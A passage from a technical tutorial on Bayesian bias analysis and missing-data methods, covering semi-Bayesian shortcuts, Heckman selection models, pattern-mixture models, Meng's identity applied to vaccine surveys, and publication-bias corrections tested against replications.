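p(θ | x) = ∫ p(θ | x, φ) p(φ | x) dφ

p(φ | x) ∝ p(φ) × ∫ p(x | θ, φ) p(θ) dθ

The shortcut uses the prior p(φ) where the full calculation uses p(φ | x). The two agree if every plausible value of φ predicts the data equally well, as in the clinic example. Greenland noted in 2005 that the bias parameters in these models are typically not identified, which is why the shortcut is often close to the full calculation. *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* uses this method, which it calls semi-Bayesian, partly because it needs fewer assumptions than a full model.

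The shortcut goes wrong when the data count against some values of φ. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people test positive, and the test detects every infection but has a specificity of either 0.99 or 0.975, with equal prior probability. At 0.975, the correction formula gives an impossible infection rate of −0.5 per cent, yet the shortcut still uses this specificity in half of its draws. With a flat prior on θ, the full calculation reduces the probability that the specificity is 0.975 to about 16 per cent, because that value predicts the data less well than 0.99 does.

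Corbin and colleagues tried four priors for sensitivity. Depending on the prior, between 1 and 88 per cent of the draws were at or below 0.76, where the results are impossible. They changed those draws to 0.77. The choice of replacement matters because, near the limit, a small change in sensitivity changes the answer a lot. With a specificity of 0.90, a sensitivity of 0.80 implies that 94 per cent of the men with lung cancer had smoked, while 0.77 implies 98.5 per cent, which quadruples the odds. A full Bayesian analysis doesn't need to replace impossible values, because they have a likelihood of zero.

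The original odds ratio between smoking and lung cancer was 8.18, and the added errors reduced it to 3.08. With priors centred near the true error rates, the shortcut's interval for the odds ratio was 2.99 to 23.17 and the full Bayesian interval was 4.44 to 48.51, both of which contain the original value. Corbin and colleagues suggest that the shortcut's interval was narrower because the shortcut understated the uncertainty about how many people in each group had really smoked.

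MacLehose and Gustafson compared the two approaches for case-control studies with misclassified exposures. They found that the results could differ substantially, but usually when the priors were unrealistic, and that analysts could detect these cases fairly easily. Otherwise the methods performed about equally well. The shortcut also cannot use prior knowledge of θ. For the analyst who expected an infection rate of 10 per cent and saw 30 per cent positive tests, it would give a median of 30 per cent instead of 18.

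### Treating the true values as unknowns

Most analysts who want the full posterior use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). A program moves through the possible values of the unknowns in small random steps, under rules that make it visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The values it visits are a sample from the posterior.

*Stress-Testing Assumptions* (Oganisian, 2026) is a practical guide to doing this for several biases with the free program Stan. Bayesian inference treats parameters and missing data alike, as unknowns with probability distributions. If the records of an exposure contain errors, each person's true exposure becomes another unknown. The analyst models how the true exposures arise, how they affect the outcome and how errors enter the records, and then samples all the unknowns together. Oganisian suggests repeating the analysis with φ fixed at several values,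 but the analyst can also use the same model with a prior that spreads φ over a range.

Stan cannot sample a true exposure directly, because it finds its way by following the slope of the posterior, and a yes-or-no quantity has no slope. The solution is to add up the two possibilities for each person. Suppose 30 per cent of people are truly exposed, the records have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and the risk of illness is 40 per cent with exposure and 20 per cent without. For someone who is ill and whose record says "exposed", the two possibilities are

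truly exposed: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.096

not exposed: 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.014

The two terms sum to 0.110, which is this person's contribution to the likelihood. For 1,000 people there are 2^1000 combinations of true exposures, but the program only has to calculate 1,000 sums of two terms and multiply them. It can also recover the probability that this person was truly exposed, which is 0.096/0.110, or 87 per cent. For someone with the same record who stayed well, the probability is 72 per cent, so the outcome provides some information about the exposure.

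A model that is not identified can be slow to sample. With 10,000 tests in the clinic example, logit θ can vary by only about 0.02 once we fix ω, but by 0.35 overall. The posterior is therefore a long, thin ridge, and a program that changes θ and ω separately must take tiny steps along it. Gustafson's way of rewriting the model solves this problem by letting the program sample logit q and log ω, which are independent here, and then subtract log ω from logit q to get logit θ. In more complicated models an exact separation may be hard to find. *Issues of parameterization and computation for posterior inference in partially identified models* (2024) also considers approximate versions, together with importance sampling, which draws from a convenient distribution and then reweights the draws.

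### Errors in a simulated divisor

Selection adds another difficulty because the likelihood is divided by Z(θ, φ), the probability that a case enters the data, which the program must compute at every step. For a single measured quantity, it can add up p(y | θ)S(y; φ) over a fine grid of values. Betancourt explains that the computation a grid requires grows exponentially with the number of quantities, so analysts usually estimate Z by simulation instead. Drawing fresh simulated cases at every step would make the computed posterior vary at random, which disrupts efficient samplers. It is better to reuse one fixed set and reweight it, as astronomers do with their injections.

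A small error in Z can still have a large effect, because the likelihood of n cases contains Z^(−n). With 100 cases, an estimate of Z that is 2 per cent too low makes the likelihood 7.5 times its correct value, and one that is 2 per cent too high makes it 0.14 times its correct value. These errors do not cancel, because the two likelihoods average 3.8 times the correct value.

Heinzel and Vitale (2025), in *When (not) to trust Monte Carlo approximations for hierarchical Bayesian inference*, show that the estimated likelihood is therefore too high on average, and most of all where Z is least certain. This tends to favour populations unlike the simulated one. They tested their formula for the bias on an integral whose true value is 1, raised to the power −100. By that formula, the average estimate is about 5.4 with 1,000 simulated draws, 1.18 with 10,000 and 1.02 with 100,000. To correct the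 likelihood, they multiply it by

exp[−n(n + 1)σ² / (2Z²)]

where σ is the standard error of the estimate of Z. An earlier correction by Farr has the opposite sign, because it averages the likelihood over the possible values of Z, whereas Heinzel and Vitale want the estimated likelihood to be right on average. Both corrections are close to 1 when there are enough simulations, so the disagreement matters mainly when the estimate of Z is already poor.

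A likelihood estimate that is right on average can still give a biased posterior, because the posterior has to be rescaled to add up to one. Heinzel and Vitale therefore estimate the total information lost through simulation error, and advise keeping it below about 0.2 bits. This limit is not very strict, since for a bell-shaped posterior it is equivalent to shifting the centre by about half a standard deviation. They also found that models with few parameters often tolerate more error than flexible ones.

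Analysts often increase the number of simulations until the answer stops changing. Betancourt warns that a stable answer can still be wrong, because the posterior does not always change smoothly with the error in Z.

### Training a neural network on selected data

For some studies nobody can write down the likelihood, but a computer can still simulate the whole process, including selection. We can draw many pairs of θ and φ from their priors, simulate the clinic's tests for each pair, and keep only the pairs whose simulation gives exactly 30 positives in 100. The remaining values of θ are a sample from the posterior. We do not need to calculate a likelihood or a divisor, because the simulation has already applied the selection.

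With complex data, almost no simulation would match the observed data exactly. In *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Jonas Arruda and colleagues instead train a neural network on simulated data that have passed through the selection, paired with the parameters that generated them. The network learns to produce an approximate posterior for any data set of that kind. Training takes many simulations, but the trained network can analyse new data in seconds.

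They first applied the method to an antibody study in Munich, which tested a group of residents for past coronavirus infection in five rounds. The participants did not match the city's population, and more test results were missing in later rounds. The researchers trained the network on 10,000 simulated data sets with the same imbalances and gaps. On 1,000 new ones, its estimates of the infection rate were more accurate than the uncorrected rate or the usual method of weighting participants to match the population. When the simulations had no missing results, the network and weighting did equally well. The network's advantage therefore came from how the two methods handled missing results, since weighting dropped people without a test result.

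In the real study, the network's median estimate was 5.96 per cent in round 3 and 11.73 per cent in round 5, compared with 6.70 and 11.19 per cent by weighting. Nobody knows the true rates, so these figures don't show which method was closer. The simulations copied the pattern of missing results from the study and generated infections from age, sex, household size and country of birth, so infected people in the simulations were no more likely to have a missing result than uninfected people with the same characteristics. If infection itself affected who gave a sample in the real study, the network would not have learned to correct for it.

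The second application used the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running study of a town in Massachusetts. Its doctors could record dementia only at an examination, so they missed people who developed it and died before the next one. A network trained on simulations with these gaps recovered the rates of dementia and death about as well as a network that had complete data. A network trained on complete data did badly when Arruda and colleagues tested it on data with gaps, especially for deaths without dementia. On the real data, the network trained with gaps gave estimates of death rates that agreed well with those from a likelihood other researchers had designed for this problem.

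In the third application, a study of coronavirus transmission enrolled households only if a child had tested positive. The available likelihood assumed that households entered regardless of who was infected. In simulations with the real enrolment rule, MCMC with that likelihood gave biased answers, while the network's posteriors were well calibrated. On the real data, the two methods' estimates differed most on how infectiousness varied with age and how transmission varied with household size, and hardly differed on the basic rate of transmission. MCMC took more than 12 hours on 96 processors, while the network took a few seconds, excluding training. The network was more accurate because only its model included the enrolment rule, so the comparison does not show that networks are better than MCMC when both use the same model.

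Arruda and colleagues argue that a wrong model of selection can be detected, because a second network can check whether the real data and the estimated posterior look like the simulated pairs. In the Framingham study, this check flagged the network trained on complete data. But it can detect a wrong model only if that model predicts different data from the correct one. If the clinic's analyst trained one network with ω = 1 and another with ω = 2, using a flat prior on logit θ for both, 30 positives in 100 would look equally typical in both checks. The first network would put the infection rate at about 30 per cent and the second at about 18 per cent.

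## Comparison with missing-data methods and selection models

Bias parameters are one of several ways to deal with incomplete data. Survey statisticians usually give some respondents more weight, medical statisticians fill in missing outcomes, and economists fit selection models. All these methods describe the joint distribution of the true values and who responded. They differ in which part of that distribution the analyst treats as known.

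### One survey, read by rows and by columns

Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people a yes-or-no question, and 600 answer, 300 of them with a yes. An analyst who ignores the 400 who did not answer reports 50 per cent. Without any assumptions about those 400, the analyst can say only that the share of all 1,000 who would say yes is between 30 per cent (if none of the 400 would) and 70 per cent (if all of them would).

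Now suppose that 40 per cent of the silent people would say yes.

| | Yes | No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Silent | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Total | 460 | 540 | 1,000 |

The estimate is then 46 per cent. A pattern-mixture model describes this table by rows, giving the share of yes among those who answered and among those who did not. A selection model describes it by columns, giving the share of yes in the whole group and the response rate for each opinion. With y for the opinion and m for whether the person answered, the two descriptions are

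pattern-mixture: p(y, m) = p(m) × p(y | m)

selection: p(y, m) = p(y) × p(m | y)

The response rate is 65 per cent (300/460) among people who would say yes and 56 per cent (300/540) among the others. The ratio of these rates, about 1.17, is the relative inclusion rate ω.

Bian, Yi and He (2025), in *Boosting Prediction with Data Missing Not at Random*, use a formula that converts one description into the other:

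p(y | silent) ∝ p(y | answered) × (odds of not answering, given y)

Here the odds of not answering are 160/300, or 0.53, for people whose answer is yes and 240/300, or 0.80, for people whose answer is no. Respondents split evenly between yes and no, so nonrespondents split in the ratio 0.53 to 0.80, which means 40 per cent of them are yes.

| Share of yes among all 1,000 | Share among the silent | Response rate, yes / no | ω |
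|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 100% / 43% | 2.33 |
| 46% | 40% | 65% / 56% | 1.17 |
| 50% | 50% | 60% / 60% | 1 |
| 70% | 100% | 43% / 100% | 0.43 |

The first and last rows show that knowing how many people did not respond limits ω, because no response rate can exceed 100 per cent. Without that number, ω could take any value, and the worst-case bounds would widen to 0 and 100 per cent.

### Describing the silent people directly

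Little (1993), in *Pattern-Mixture Models for Multivariate Incomplete Data*, set out the description by rows as an alternative to selection models. Its advantage is that it separates the unknown part from what the data determine. The 600 answers determine the first row but not how the second row divides, so the analyst has to supply that division. The disadvantage is that the analyst has to combine the rows to get the quantity of interest. Davidian (2017) notes in *Pattern Mixture Models* that a selection model, by contrast, includes the distribution of the full data explicitly.

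A follow-up can supply the missing figure. If interviewers reach a random 50 of the people who did not answer and 20 say yes, the estimate for the whole group is 46 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 40 to 52. Most of that uncertainty comes from the follow-up interviews, because there are only 50 of them, compared with 600 original answers.

Without a follow-up, the analyst needs a prior. Daly-Grafstein and Gustafson (2023), in *Partial identification for discrete data with nonignorable missing outcomes*, start with a flat prior on the share of nonrespondents who would say yes. In this survey, ignoring chance variation, that makes every overall share from 30 to 70 per cent equally probable. They then add assumptions that a researcher may be able to defend, such as the direction of the bias. If nonrespondents are less likely than respondents to say yes, the range narrows to 30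 to 50 per cent.

### Weighting and imputation

The usual forms of weighting and imputation try to explain the gaps with recorded information. Suppose the survey's address list includes everyone's age.

| | Asked | Answered | Said yes | Share of yes among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 500 | 200 | 68 | 34% |
| 45 and over | 500 | 400 | 232 | 58% |

Inverse-probability weighting divides each answer by the probability of getting it. Two in five younger people answered, so each of their answers counts 2.5 times, while each older person's counts 1.25 times. The weighted number of yes answers is 68 × 2.5 + 232 × 1.25, or 460, so the estimate is again 46 per cent.

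Imputation fills in the missing answers instead. A computer gives each silent younger person a yes with a probability of about 0.34, and each silent older person a yes with a probability of about 0.58. Filling in the table only once would treat guesses as real answers. In multiple imputation, the analyst therefore repeats the process M times, drawing new values for the two probabilities from their posteriors each time, and combines the results:

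total variance = average variance within a completed table + (1 + 1/M) × variance between tables

The second term represents the uncertainty about the missing answers.

Weighting and imputation both give 46 per cent without a bias parameter because they assume that the data are missing at random, meaning that nonrespondents resemble respondents of the same age. If that is false, both methods need an adjustment that must come from outside the data. Without the ages, an analyst could get 46 per cent by weighting each yes by 1.53 and each no by 1.80, but those weights come from assumed response rates of 65 and 56 per cent. An imputer would get the same result by multiplying the odds of a yes among nonrespondents by two thirds.

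Weighting becomes unstable when some group rarely responds, because a few people then represent many. Imputation can use incomplete records that simple weighting discards, but it needs a model of the outcome as well as one of the response, as Bian and colleagues point out for their version.

Now suppose that nobody recorded age. The table still describes how the data arose, but an unrecorded trait links opinions to response. This is a shared-parameter model:

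p(y, m | b) = p(y | b) × p(m | b)

Here b is the hidden trait, and opinion and response are independent given b. Such models suit repeated measurements. For example, the rate at which a patient's health declines may affect both the test results and the chance of dropping out, and the early results give some evidence about that rate. The single question in our survey gives no such evidence, so the analyst would have to assume all the figures in the table.

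### Heckman's correction

The economist James Heckman gave the best-known selection model in *Sample selection bias as a specification error* (1979, reprinted 2013). Suppose the survey asks about income, y. Income depends on recorded characteristics x, such as schooling, and an error v:

y = α + xβ + v

A person answers if zγ + ε is above zero, where z contains characteristics that affect response and ε is a second error. The errors v and ε are jointly normal with mean zero, standard deviations σ and 1, and correlation φ, the bias parameter. If φ is positive, people who are unusually willing to answer also tend to have unusually high incomes for their characteristics.

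The correction takes three steps. First, in a joint bell curve, people with a given ε have an average v of φσε. Second, people with characteristics z answer only if ε is above −zγ. The average of ε above that cut-off is

λ(zγ) = g(zγ) / G(zγ)

where g is the height of the standard bell curve and G the area to its left, so G(zγ) is the probability of answering. Third, putting these together gives the average income of people who answered:

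E(y | x, z, answered) = α + xβ + φσλ(zγ)

Ordinary regression leaves out the last term. If 60 per cent of people with a given set of characteristics answer, λ is 0.64. With φ = 0.16 and σ = £10,000, respondents earn about £1,000 more on average than everyone with those characteristics. If 90 per cent answer, the gap falls to about £300.

Heckman therefore treated selection bias as omitted-variable bias. The analyst uses the full list of people asked to estimate each person's probability of answering, calculates λ from that probability, and includes λ in the regression for respondents. The coefficient of λ is an estimate of φσ.

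For yes-or-no answers, we can assume people say yes when an underlying score is above zero. Our 46 per cent then corresponds to a φ of about 0.16. The estimate is 30 per cent when φ is 1 and 70 per cent when φ is −1, so the model's two extremes match the worst-case bounds.

### Where the estimate of the correlation comes from

In the original survey, every value of φ fits the 300 yes answers, 300 no answers and 400 non-responses equally well. If the survey asks about income instead, however, a standard program will report an estimate of φ. The information for that estimate comes either from the assumed bell curve or from a variable that affects response but not income.

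If x and z are the same, λ is a curved function of variables already in the regression. Any curvature in the relation between income and those variables then counts as evidence of selection, although the relation might be curved even without selection. λ is also nearly straight over much of its range. As the response rate rises from 50 to 84 per cent, λ falls from 0.80 to 0.29 and never differs from a straight line by more than about 0.03. *Point-identifying semiparametric sample selection models with no excluded variable* (Kim and Lee, 2025) notes that Heckman's estimators can perform poorly in this situation.

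A variable that affects only whether people respond is a better source of information. Suppose the survey promises a payment to 500 people chosen by lottery, and 400 of them answer, of whom 194 (48.5 per cent) say yes. Of another 500 who are not promised payment, 200 answer, of whom 106 (53 per cent) say yes. Because the groups were chosen by lottery, the true share of yes is about the same in both, so the higher share in the group where fewer people answered suggests that people who would say yes are more likely to answer. Fitting the selection model gives a φ of about 0.18 and an estimate of 46 per cent for the true share.

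That estimate is imprecise. Even if φ were zero, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in ten, and the 95 per cent interval for the share of yes answers runs from about 37 to 55 per cent. The payment also narrows the worst-case bounds, without assuming a bell curve. Only 100 people in the paid group did not respond, so the share must lie between 39 and 59 per cent. The unpaid group's bounds are wider and do not narrow this range further.

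The payment must not change people's opinions or how those opinions relate to willingness to answer. *A Distribution Regression Approach to Censored Selection Models* (2025) shows that such assumptions can be tested if the variable takes more than two values, for example three sizes of payment.

Adding an assumption can also make the Bayesian answer less precise. In one of Daly-Grafstein and Gustafson's examples, assuming such a variable slightly narrowed the bounds but widened the 90 and 95 per cent intervals. The assumption links the unknown shares in the two groups, so they reach extreme values at the same time instead of partly cancelling out.

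Copas and Li (1997), in *Inference for Non-random Samples*, examined how results change as the analyst varies a parameter of this kind, which is zero for a random sample. Varying φ makes sense when its estimate would depend mostly on an assumed shape. In our survey, raising φ from 0 to 0.1 lowers the estimate by 2.6 percentage points, more than the 2.0-point standard error an analyst would report for the 600 answers. Copas and Li found that allowing for such bias weakens the significance of treatment effects, sometimes substantially.

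The tutorial *Selection Models* points out that parametric selection models are poorly suited to testing assumptions about missing data, because the model's form already determines the parameter the analyst wants to vary. For decision makers who want a single conclusion, *Incorporating prior beliefs about selection bias into the analysis of randomized trials* instead proposes putting priors on interpretable bias parameters.

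### Other ways to identify the missing part

Researchers have recently looked for weaker assumptions than Heckman's. Gomes, Radice and colleagues replace his joint normal distribution with other distributions in *Copula selection models for non-Gaussian responses that are missing not at random*. *Poisson Regression under Multivariate Sample Selection* (2026) keeps the normal distribution and proves that a model for counts with several selection steps can be identified without a variable that affects only selection.

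Kim and Lee do not assume a bell curve, but they do assume that the selection bias depends only on a person's probability of answering. Suppose people with 10 and 18 years of schooling are equally likely to answer, while those in between are more likely to. The bias is then the same at 10 and 18 years, so the difference between the two groups' average incomes is the effect of eight years of schooling. This relies on income rising in a straight line with schooling. The method also cannot separate the overall level α from the selection bias, so it can estimate differences in income but not the average income of everyone asked.

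They applied it to racial and gender wage gaps in the United States. Their estimates often fell outside the bounds from an earlier method that assumes a linear selection rule, which suggests that the choice of assumptions matters in practice.

In *Weighting-Based Identification and Estimation in Graphical Models of Missing Data*, Guo and Nabi (2026) use a causal diagram to represent why values are missing, and put no restrictions on the distribution of the values. Suppose a questionnaire asks about income and voting, and whether people reveal their income depends on how they vote, while whether they reveal their vote depends on their income. The data are missing not at random, but the joint distribution of income and vote is identified if nothing else influences whether people reveal each answer. Among people who revealed their vote, the analyst can estimate how likely each party's voters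 were to reveal their income. Among people who revealed their income, the analyst can estimate how likely people at each income were to reveal their vote. Weighting each complete record by one over the product of these two probabilities recovers the distribution for the whole population. Guo and Nabi give an algorithm for checking whether a more complicated diagram allows this kind of weighting. The weighting generally fails when a value affects its own chance of being missing, as in our survey.

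Bian and colleagues describe another option, a shadow variable, which is related to a person's answer but does not affect whether the person responds once we know that answer. Party membership listed in a public register could be an example.

| | Asked | Said yes | Said no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 480 | 225 | 75 |
| Party B | 520 | 75 | 225 |

If response depends only on opinion, each recorded yes stands for the same number of people in both parties, and so does each recorded no. Calling these numbers w_yes and w_no, we have

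480 = 225 w_yes + 75 w_no

520 = 75 w_yes + 225 w_no

The solution is w_yes = 1.53 and w_no = 1.80, the same weights as before, so 46 per cent of the 1,000 would say yes. We can now identify the bias from the data, but only because we assumed that party has no effect of its own on response.

### Two models with the same fit

Suppose instead that response depends on party and not on opinion. Within each party, people who didn't answer would then have the same split of opinion as those who did, so 75 per cent of party A and 25 per cent of party B would say yes, a total of 490 people, or 49 per cent. Both models reproduce the register and the 600 answers exactly, so no test on these data can distinguish between them.

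Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that for any fitted model in which data are missing not at random, there is a missing-at-random model that fits the observed data equally well. Their construction writes the fitted model in pattern-mixture form and keeps its predictions about who answers and what they say. It replaces only the predictions for the missing values, using the distribution that missing at random would imply for people with the same recorded values. The observed data don't constrain those predictions, so the fit is unchanged.

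No general test can therefore show whether data are missing at random. Heckman's model allows a test of φ = 0, but the test is valid only if the rest of the model is right. If incomes are skewed, the test may reject φ = 0 because of the skew, even when there is no selection. A particular model can still fit badly, whether or not it assumes that data are missing at random.

Molenberghs and colleagues illustrated this with a survey of 2,074 people, taken a month before Slovenia's plebiscite on independence. It asked whether people favoured independence and whether they would vote, and many answered "don't know" to one or both. They wanted to estimate the share who would turn out and vote yes. The worst-case bounds on that share were 69 and about 90 per cent. Dropping every incomplete record gave 92.8 per cent, more than the share would be even if every "don't know" had meant yes.

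An earlier analysis with nine models of the missing answers gave estimates from 74 to 89 per cent. Four of the models fitted the observed table perfectly but disagreed about the missing answers. All four had the same missing-at-random counterpart, which gave 89.2 per cent. The actual share in the plebiscite was 88.5 per cent. Molenberghs and colleagues take this as support for using missing at random as the main analysis. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one survey, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the counterpart to be closer to the truth than the four models.

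### Choosing between specified models

An analyst can sometimes compare two specific models of missingness. *Selecting among Missingness Models for Sequential Outcomes with Nonignorable Nonresponse* (Wang, Liu and Luo, 2026) develops a test for studies that measure one outcome early and another later. In one model, whether a person reports the second outcome depends on whether they reported the first, while in the other it depends on the value of the first outcome. The analyst first checks whether the data can distinguish the fitted models and, if they can, tests which fits better.

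In simulations where one of the models was true, the test selected it in at least 91.5 per cent of data sets with 1,000 people and in all data sets with 2,000 or more. In other simulations both effects were present, so neither model was right. The test then usually favoured neither, although one model gave much better estimates. For a yes-or-no outcome, that model's 95 per cent intervals contained the true value about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the other model.

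Wang and colleagues also applied the test to 14,125 participants in a study of Job Corps, an American training programme. The outcomes were whether people had gained a qualification after 30 months and their weekly earnings in the fourth year. The first model did clearly better on the test, but the choice of model hardly changed the estimated effect of a qualification on earnings, which was about $54.50 a week under the first model and $53.50 under the other. Wang and colleagues warn that a better fit does not show that a model correctly describes why the data are missing. The theorem of Molenberghs and colleagues also implies that the better-fitting model has a missing-at-random counterpart that fits just as well.

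### Measurement error as missing true values

The lecture notes *Missing Information and Selection Effects* point out that when a value is measured imperfectly, the true value is still missing. In these terms, our survey is missing all 1,000 true opinions, not just the 400 with no recorded answer, because the 600 recorded answers are only imperfect evidence of what those respondents think.

Suppose one in ten people who oppose the proposal tell the interviewer they favour it, and everyone who favours it says so. The recorded 50 per cent then implies that 44 per cent of respondents really favour it. If people who favour it are also 1.17 times as likely to answer, the estimate for all 1,000 falls to 41 per cent. A missing-data analyst could reach the same figure by imputing true opinions for everyone, given a validation sample or some other source for the error rate. Adjusting only for nonresponse,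 with the recorded answers assumed correct, would give 46 per cent.

An explicit bias model has separate parameters for willingness to answer and for false answers. Follow-up interviews can help estimate the first, and a check against voting records can help estimate the second, even if the two studies involved different people. The analyst can add more parameters in the same way and see how much each contributes to the uncertainty.

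A bias model requires the analyst to justify a prior for every parameter, because the three counts in our survey can't separate reluctance to answer from false answers. Weighting and imputation have standard software and conventions, so their users have fewer choices to make and readers have fewer to check. If good records explain most of the missing data and the measurements are accurate, a bias model adds work without changing the answer much.

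| Method | What it needs | What it assumes silently | Covers measurement error? | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bounds | The number of missing cases and the possible range of values | Recorded values are correct | Only with limits on the error rates | Few gaps, or readers who dispute every assumption |
| Inverse-probability weighting | The probability that each respondent would answer | Records explain the gaps, and every group had some chance of answering | No, unless combined with a separate correction | Good records on nonrespondents, and many questions to analyse with the same weights |
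| Multiple imputation | A model of missing values given recorded ones | Silent people resemble respondents with the same records | Yes, with validation data | Gaps scattered across many variables |
| Pattern-mixture model | A figure or prior for the missing cases | The follow-up or expert describes the missing cases well | Only with an added error model | Experts or follow-up interviews can describe the missing cases |
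| Selection model | An equation for response, and preferably a variable that affects only response | The errors have the assumed shape, and the variable has no other effect | Only with an added error model | A lottery or similar accident changed who answered |
| Shared-parameter model | Usually repeated measurements of each person | One hidden trait explains the link between values and gaps | Random error in repeated measurements, but not a constant bias | Patients whose decline makes them drop out |
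| Explicit bias model | A likelihood and a prior for each bias | The model includes every important bias | Yes | Several biases at once, with outside evidence about each |

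## Testing bias models where the truth is known

A model of a bias can look reasonable and still make estimates less accurate. Researchers can test such models on problems where someone later learned the truth, or in simulations where they set the truth themselves.

### Vaccination surveys and official counts

In 2021, several American surveys asked adults whether they had received a first dose of a coronavirus vaccine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was also counting doses, so the answers could be checked against an official figure. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) made this comparison for three online surveys. Delphi-Facebook invited active Facebook users, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse contacted households whose phone number or email address it had. Axios-Ipsos used a panel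 recruited by post, and the pollster gave tablets and internet access to members who had none.

| Survey | Responses per wave | Error by May 2021 | Random sample with the same typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 | 17 points | 8 people |
| Household Pulse | 75,000 | 14 points | 12 people |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 | 4.2 points | 136 people |

The two large surveys overestimated uptake, and their margins of error were far too small to account for the difference. The Axios-Ipsos survey had much wider intervals, which contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The official count may have been incomplete, because some states reported late. But even if it had missed a tenth of vaccinated adults, most of the Facebook survey's error would remain.

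### Meng's identity

The last column of the table follows from an identity by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, a member of the team. Suppose a population has N people, person i has the value y_i, and the population average is θ. Let R_i be 1 if the survey records person i and 0 if not, and let n be the number recorded. The error of the survey's average ȳ is

ȳ − θ = (1/n) Σ R_i (y_i − θ)

The sum runs over the whole population. Since y_i − θ averages zero, dividing the sum by N instead of n would give the covariance of R and y. The error is therefore N/n times that covariance. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, so

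ȳ − θ = (N/n) × φ × σ_R × σ_y

Here φ is the correlation between being recorded and the answer, which serves as the bias parameter. R is a yes-or-no quantity with average n/N, so its standard deviation σ_R is √[(n/N)(1 − n/N)]. Substituting this gives Meng's identity:

ȳ − θ = φ × √[(N − n)/n] × σ_y

There are about 255 million American adults, so for the Facebook survey the square root is about 32. With uptake near 60 per cent, σ_y is 0.49, so an error of 17 points requires a φ of about 0.01. In a random sample of any size, φ would typically be much smaller, about 1/√N, or 0.00006. Even the survey's φ is small, because it recorded only one adult in a thousand. If true uptake was 60 per cent and the survey reported 77, vaccinated adults were 2.2 times as likely as unvaccinated ones to enter the data.

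We can find the size of the equivalent random sample by setting its typical error, σ_y/√k for k people, equal to the survey's actual error. For the Facebook survey, k is 0.24/0.17², or about 8.

The identity cannot correct a survey by itself, because calculating φ requires knowing θ. Bradley and colleagues obtained φ by putting the CDC's figure into the formula, so their value also includes any measurement errors, such as misunderstood questions.

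An analyst also cannot safely carry φ over from one month to another. If vaccinated adults were always 2.2 times as likely to enter the data, the survey would overestimate vaccination by about 3 percentage points when 3 per cent of adults were vaccinated and by 17 points when 60 per cent were. φ would also rise, even though nobody's willingness to respond had changed. The relative inclusion rate ω would stay the same, so setting a prior on it is easier.

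After weighting, φ is the correlation between the answer and each person's weight, with people not recorded given a weight of zero. Weighting also reduces n to the effective sample size, so it helps only if φ falls enough to compensate. The Facebook survey did not weight by education, and its weighted sample underrepresented people without a degree by almost 20 percentage points. But this can't fully explain the error, since the Household Pulse weighted by education and race and its estimate was still more than 10 points too high in late May.

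Recruitment seems to have mattered more. When the team reweighted a March wave of Axios-Ipsos by age and gender alone, as the Facebook survey did, the wave overestimated uptake by 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey. But a small sample doesn't guarantee quality, since two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that the team examined also missed the official figure.

### Repeating published experiments

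Publication bias allows a different test, of whether correcting for selection brings an estimate closer to the truth. Suppose many teams study an effect whose true size equals one standard error of a typical study. About 17 per cent will get a significant result in the expected direction, and their estimates will average 2.5 times the true effect. If journals publish only those studies, a meta-analysis will overestimate the effect by the same factor.

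Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020) compared 15 psychology meta-analyses with large replications on the same topics by groups of laboratories. The laboratories had registered their plans in advance, so publication bias should not have affected the replications. In 12 of the 15 pairs, the meta-analysis and the replication differed significantly. On average, the effects estimated by the meta-analyses were almost three times as large as those found in the replications.

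They then tried three corrections. Trim and fill adds mirror images of small studies with unusually large effects. A selection model with one step estimates how much less likely nonsignificant results are to appear. PET-PEESE fits a line or curve relating each study's effect to its standard error, and estimates the effect that a study with no random error would find.

Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Bayesian meta‐analysis*, repeated the comparison with these and other methods, including their own, which averages over 36 models. The errors below are in standard deviations of the outcome.

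| Correction | Average estimate divided by average replication result | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 0.31 |
| Trim and fill | 2.3 | 0.26 |
| One-step selection model | 2.2 | 0.25 |
| PET-PEESE | 1.3 | 0.26 |
| Average over 36 models | 1.2 | 0.16 |

All the corrections narrowed the gap, but the first two left most of it. PET-PEESE came much closer on average, but it overestimated some effects and underestimated others, so its typical error was no smaller than that of the first two.

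These comparisons treat the replications as the truth, an assumption that Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022) question in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*. They took 13 of the meta-analyses, excluded every significant result in the expected direction, and averaged the rest. If journals select only on significance, this should correct for even the most extreme publication bias. Yet in 62 per cent of cases the remaining studies still gave a larger effect than the replication.

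One possible reason is that the two kinds of study measured different things. In an experiment on prejudice, for example, non-Muslim British students had imagined meeting a British Muslim. The replication used Muslims as the outgroup at 34 of its 35 sites, but those sites were in nine countries where attitudes to Muslims probably differ. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.72, so the meta-analyses were a reasonable guide to which effects were larger.

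Lewis and colleagues assume that all nonsignificant results have the same chance of publication. If results that narrowly miss significance are easier to publish than those that show no effect, the studies they kept are also a biased selection, and publication bias could explain more of the difference than they allow.

### Averaging over selection rules

The 36 models combine three choices: whether the effect is zero, whether it varies between studies, and which of nine treatments of publication bias to use. One treatment assumes no bias, six use selection functions with steps at different significance levels, and two use the regressions from PET-PEESE. The analyst gives the models without bias a total prior probability of one half and divides the rest equally between the selection functions and the regressions. Bayes' rule then updates each model's probability by how well it predicted the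 data, and the final estimate averages all 36 models, weighted by their updated probabilities.

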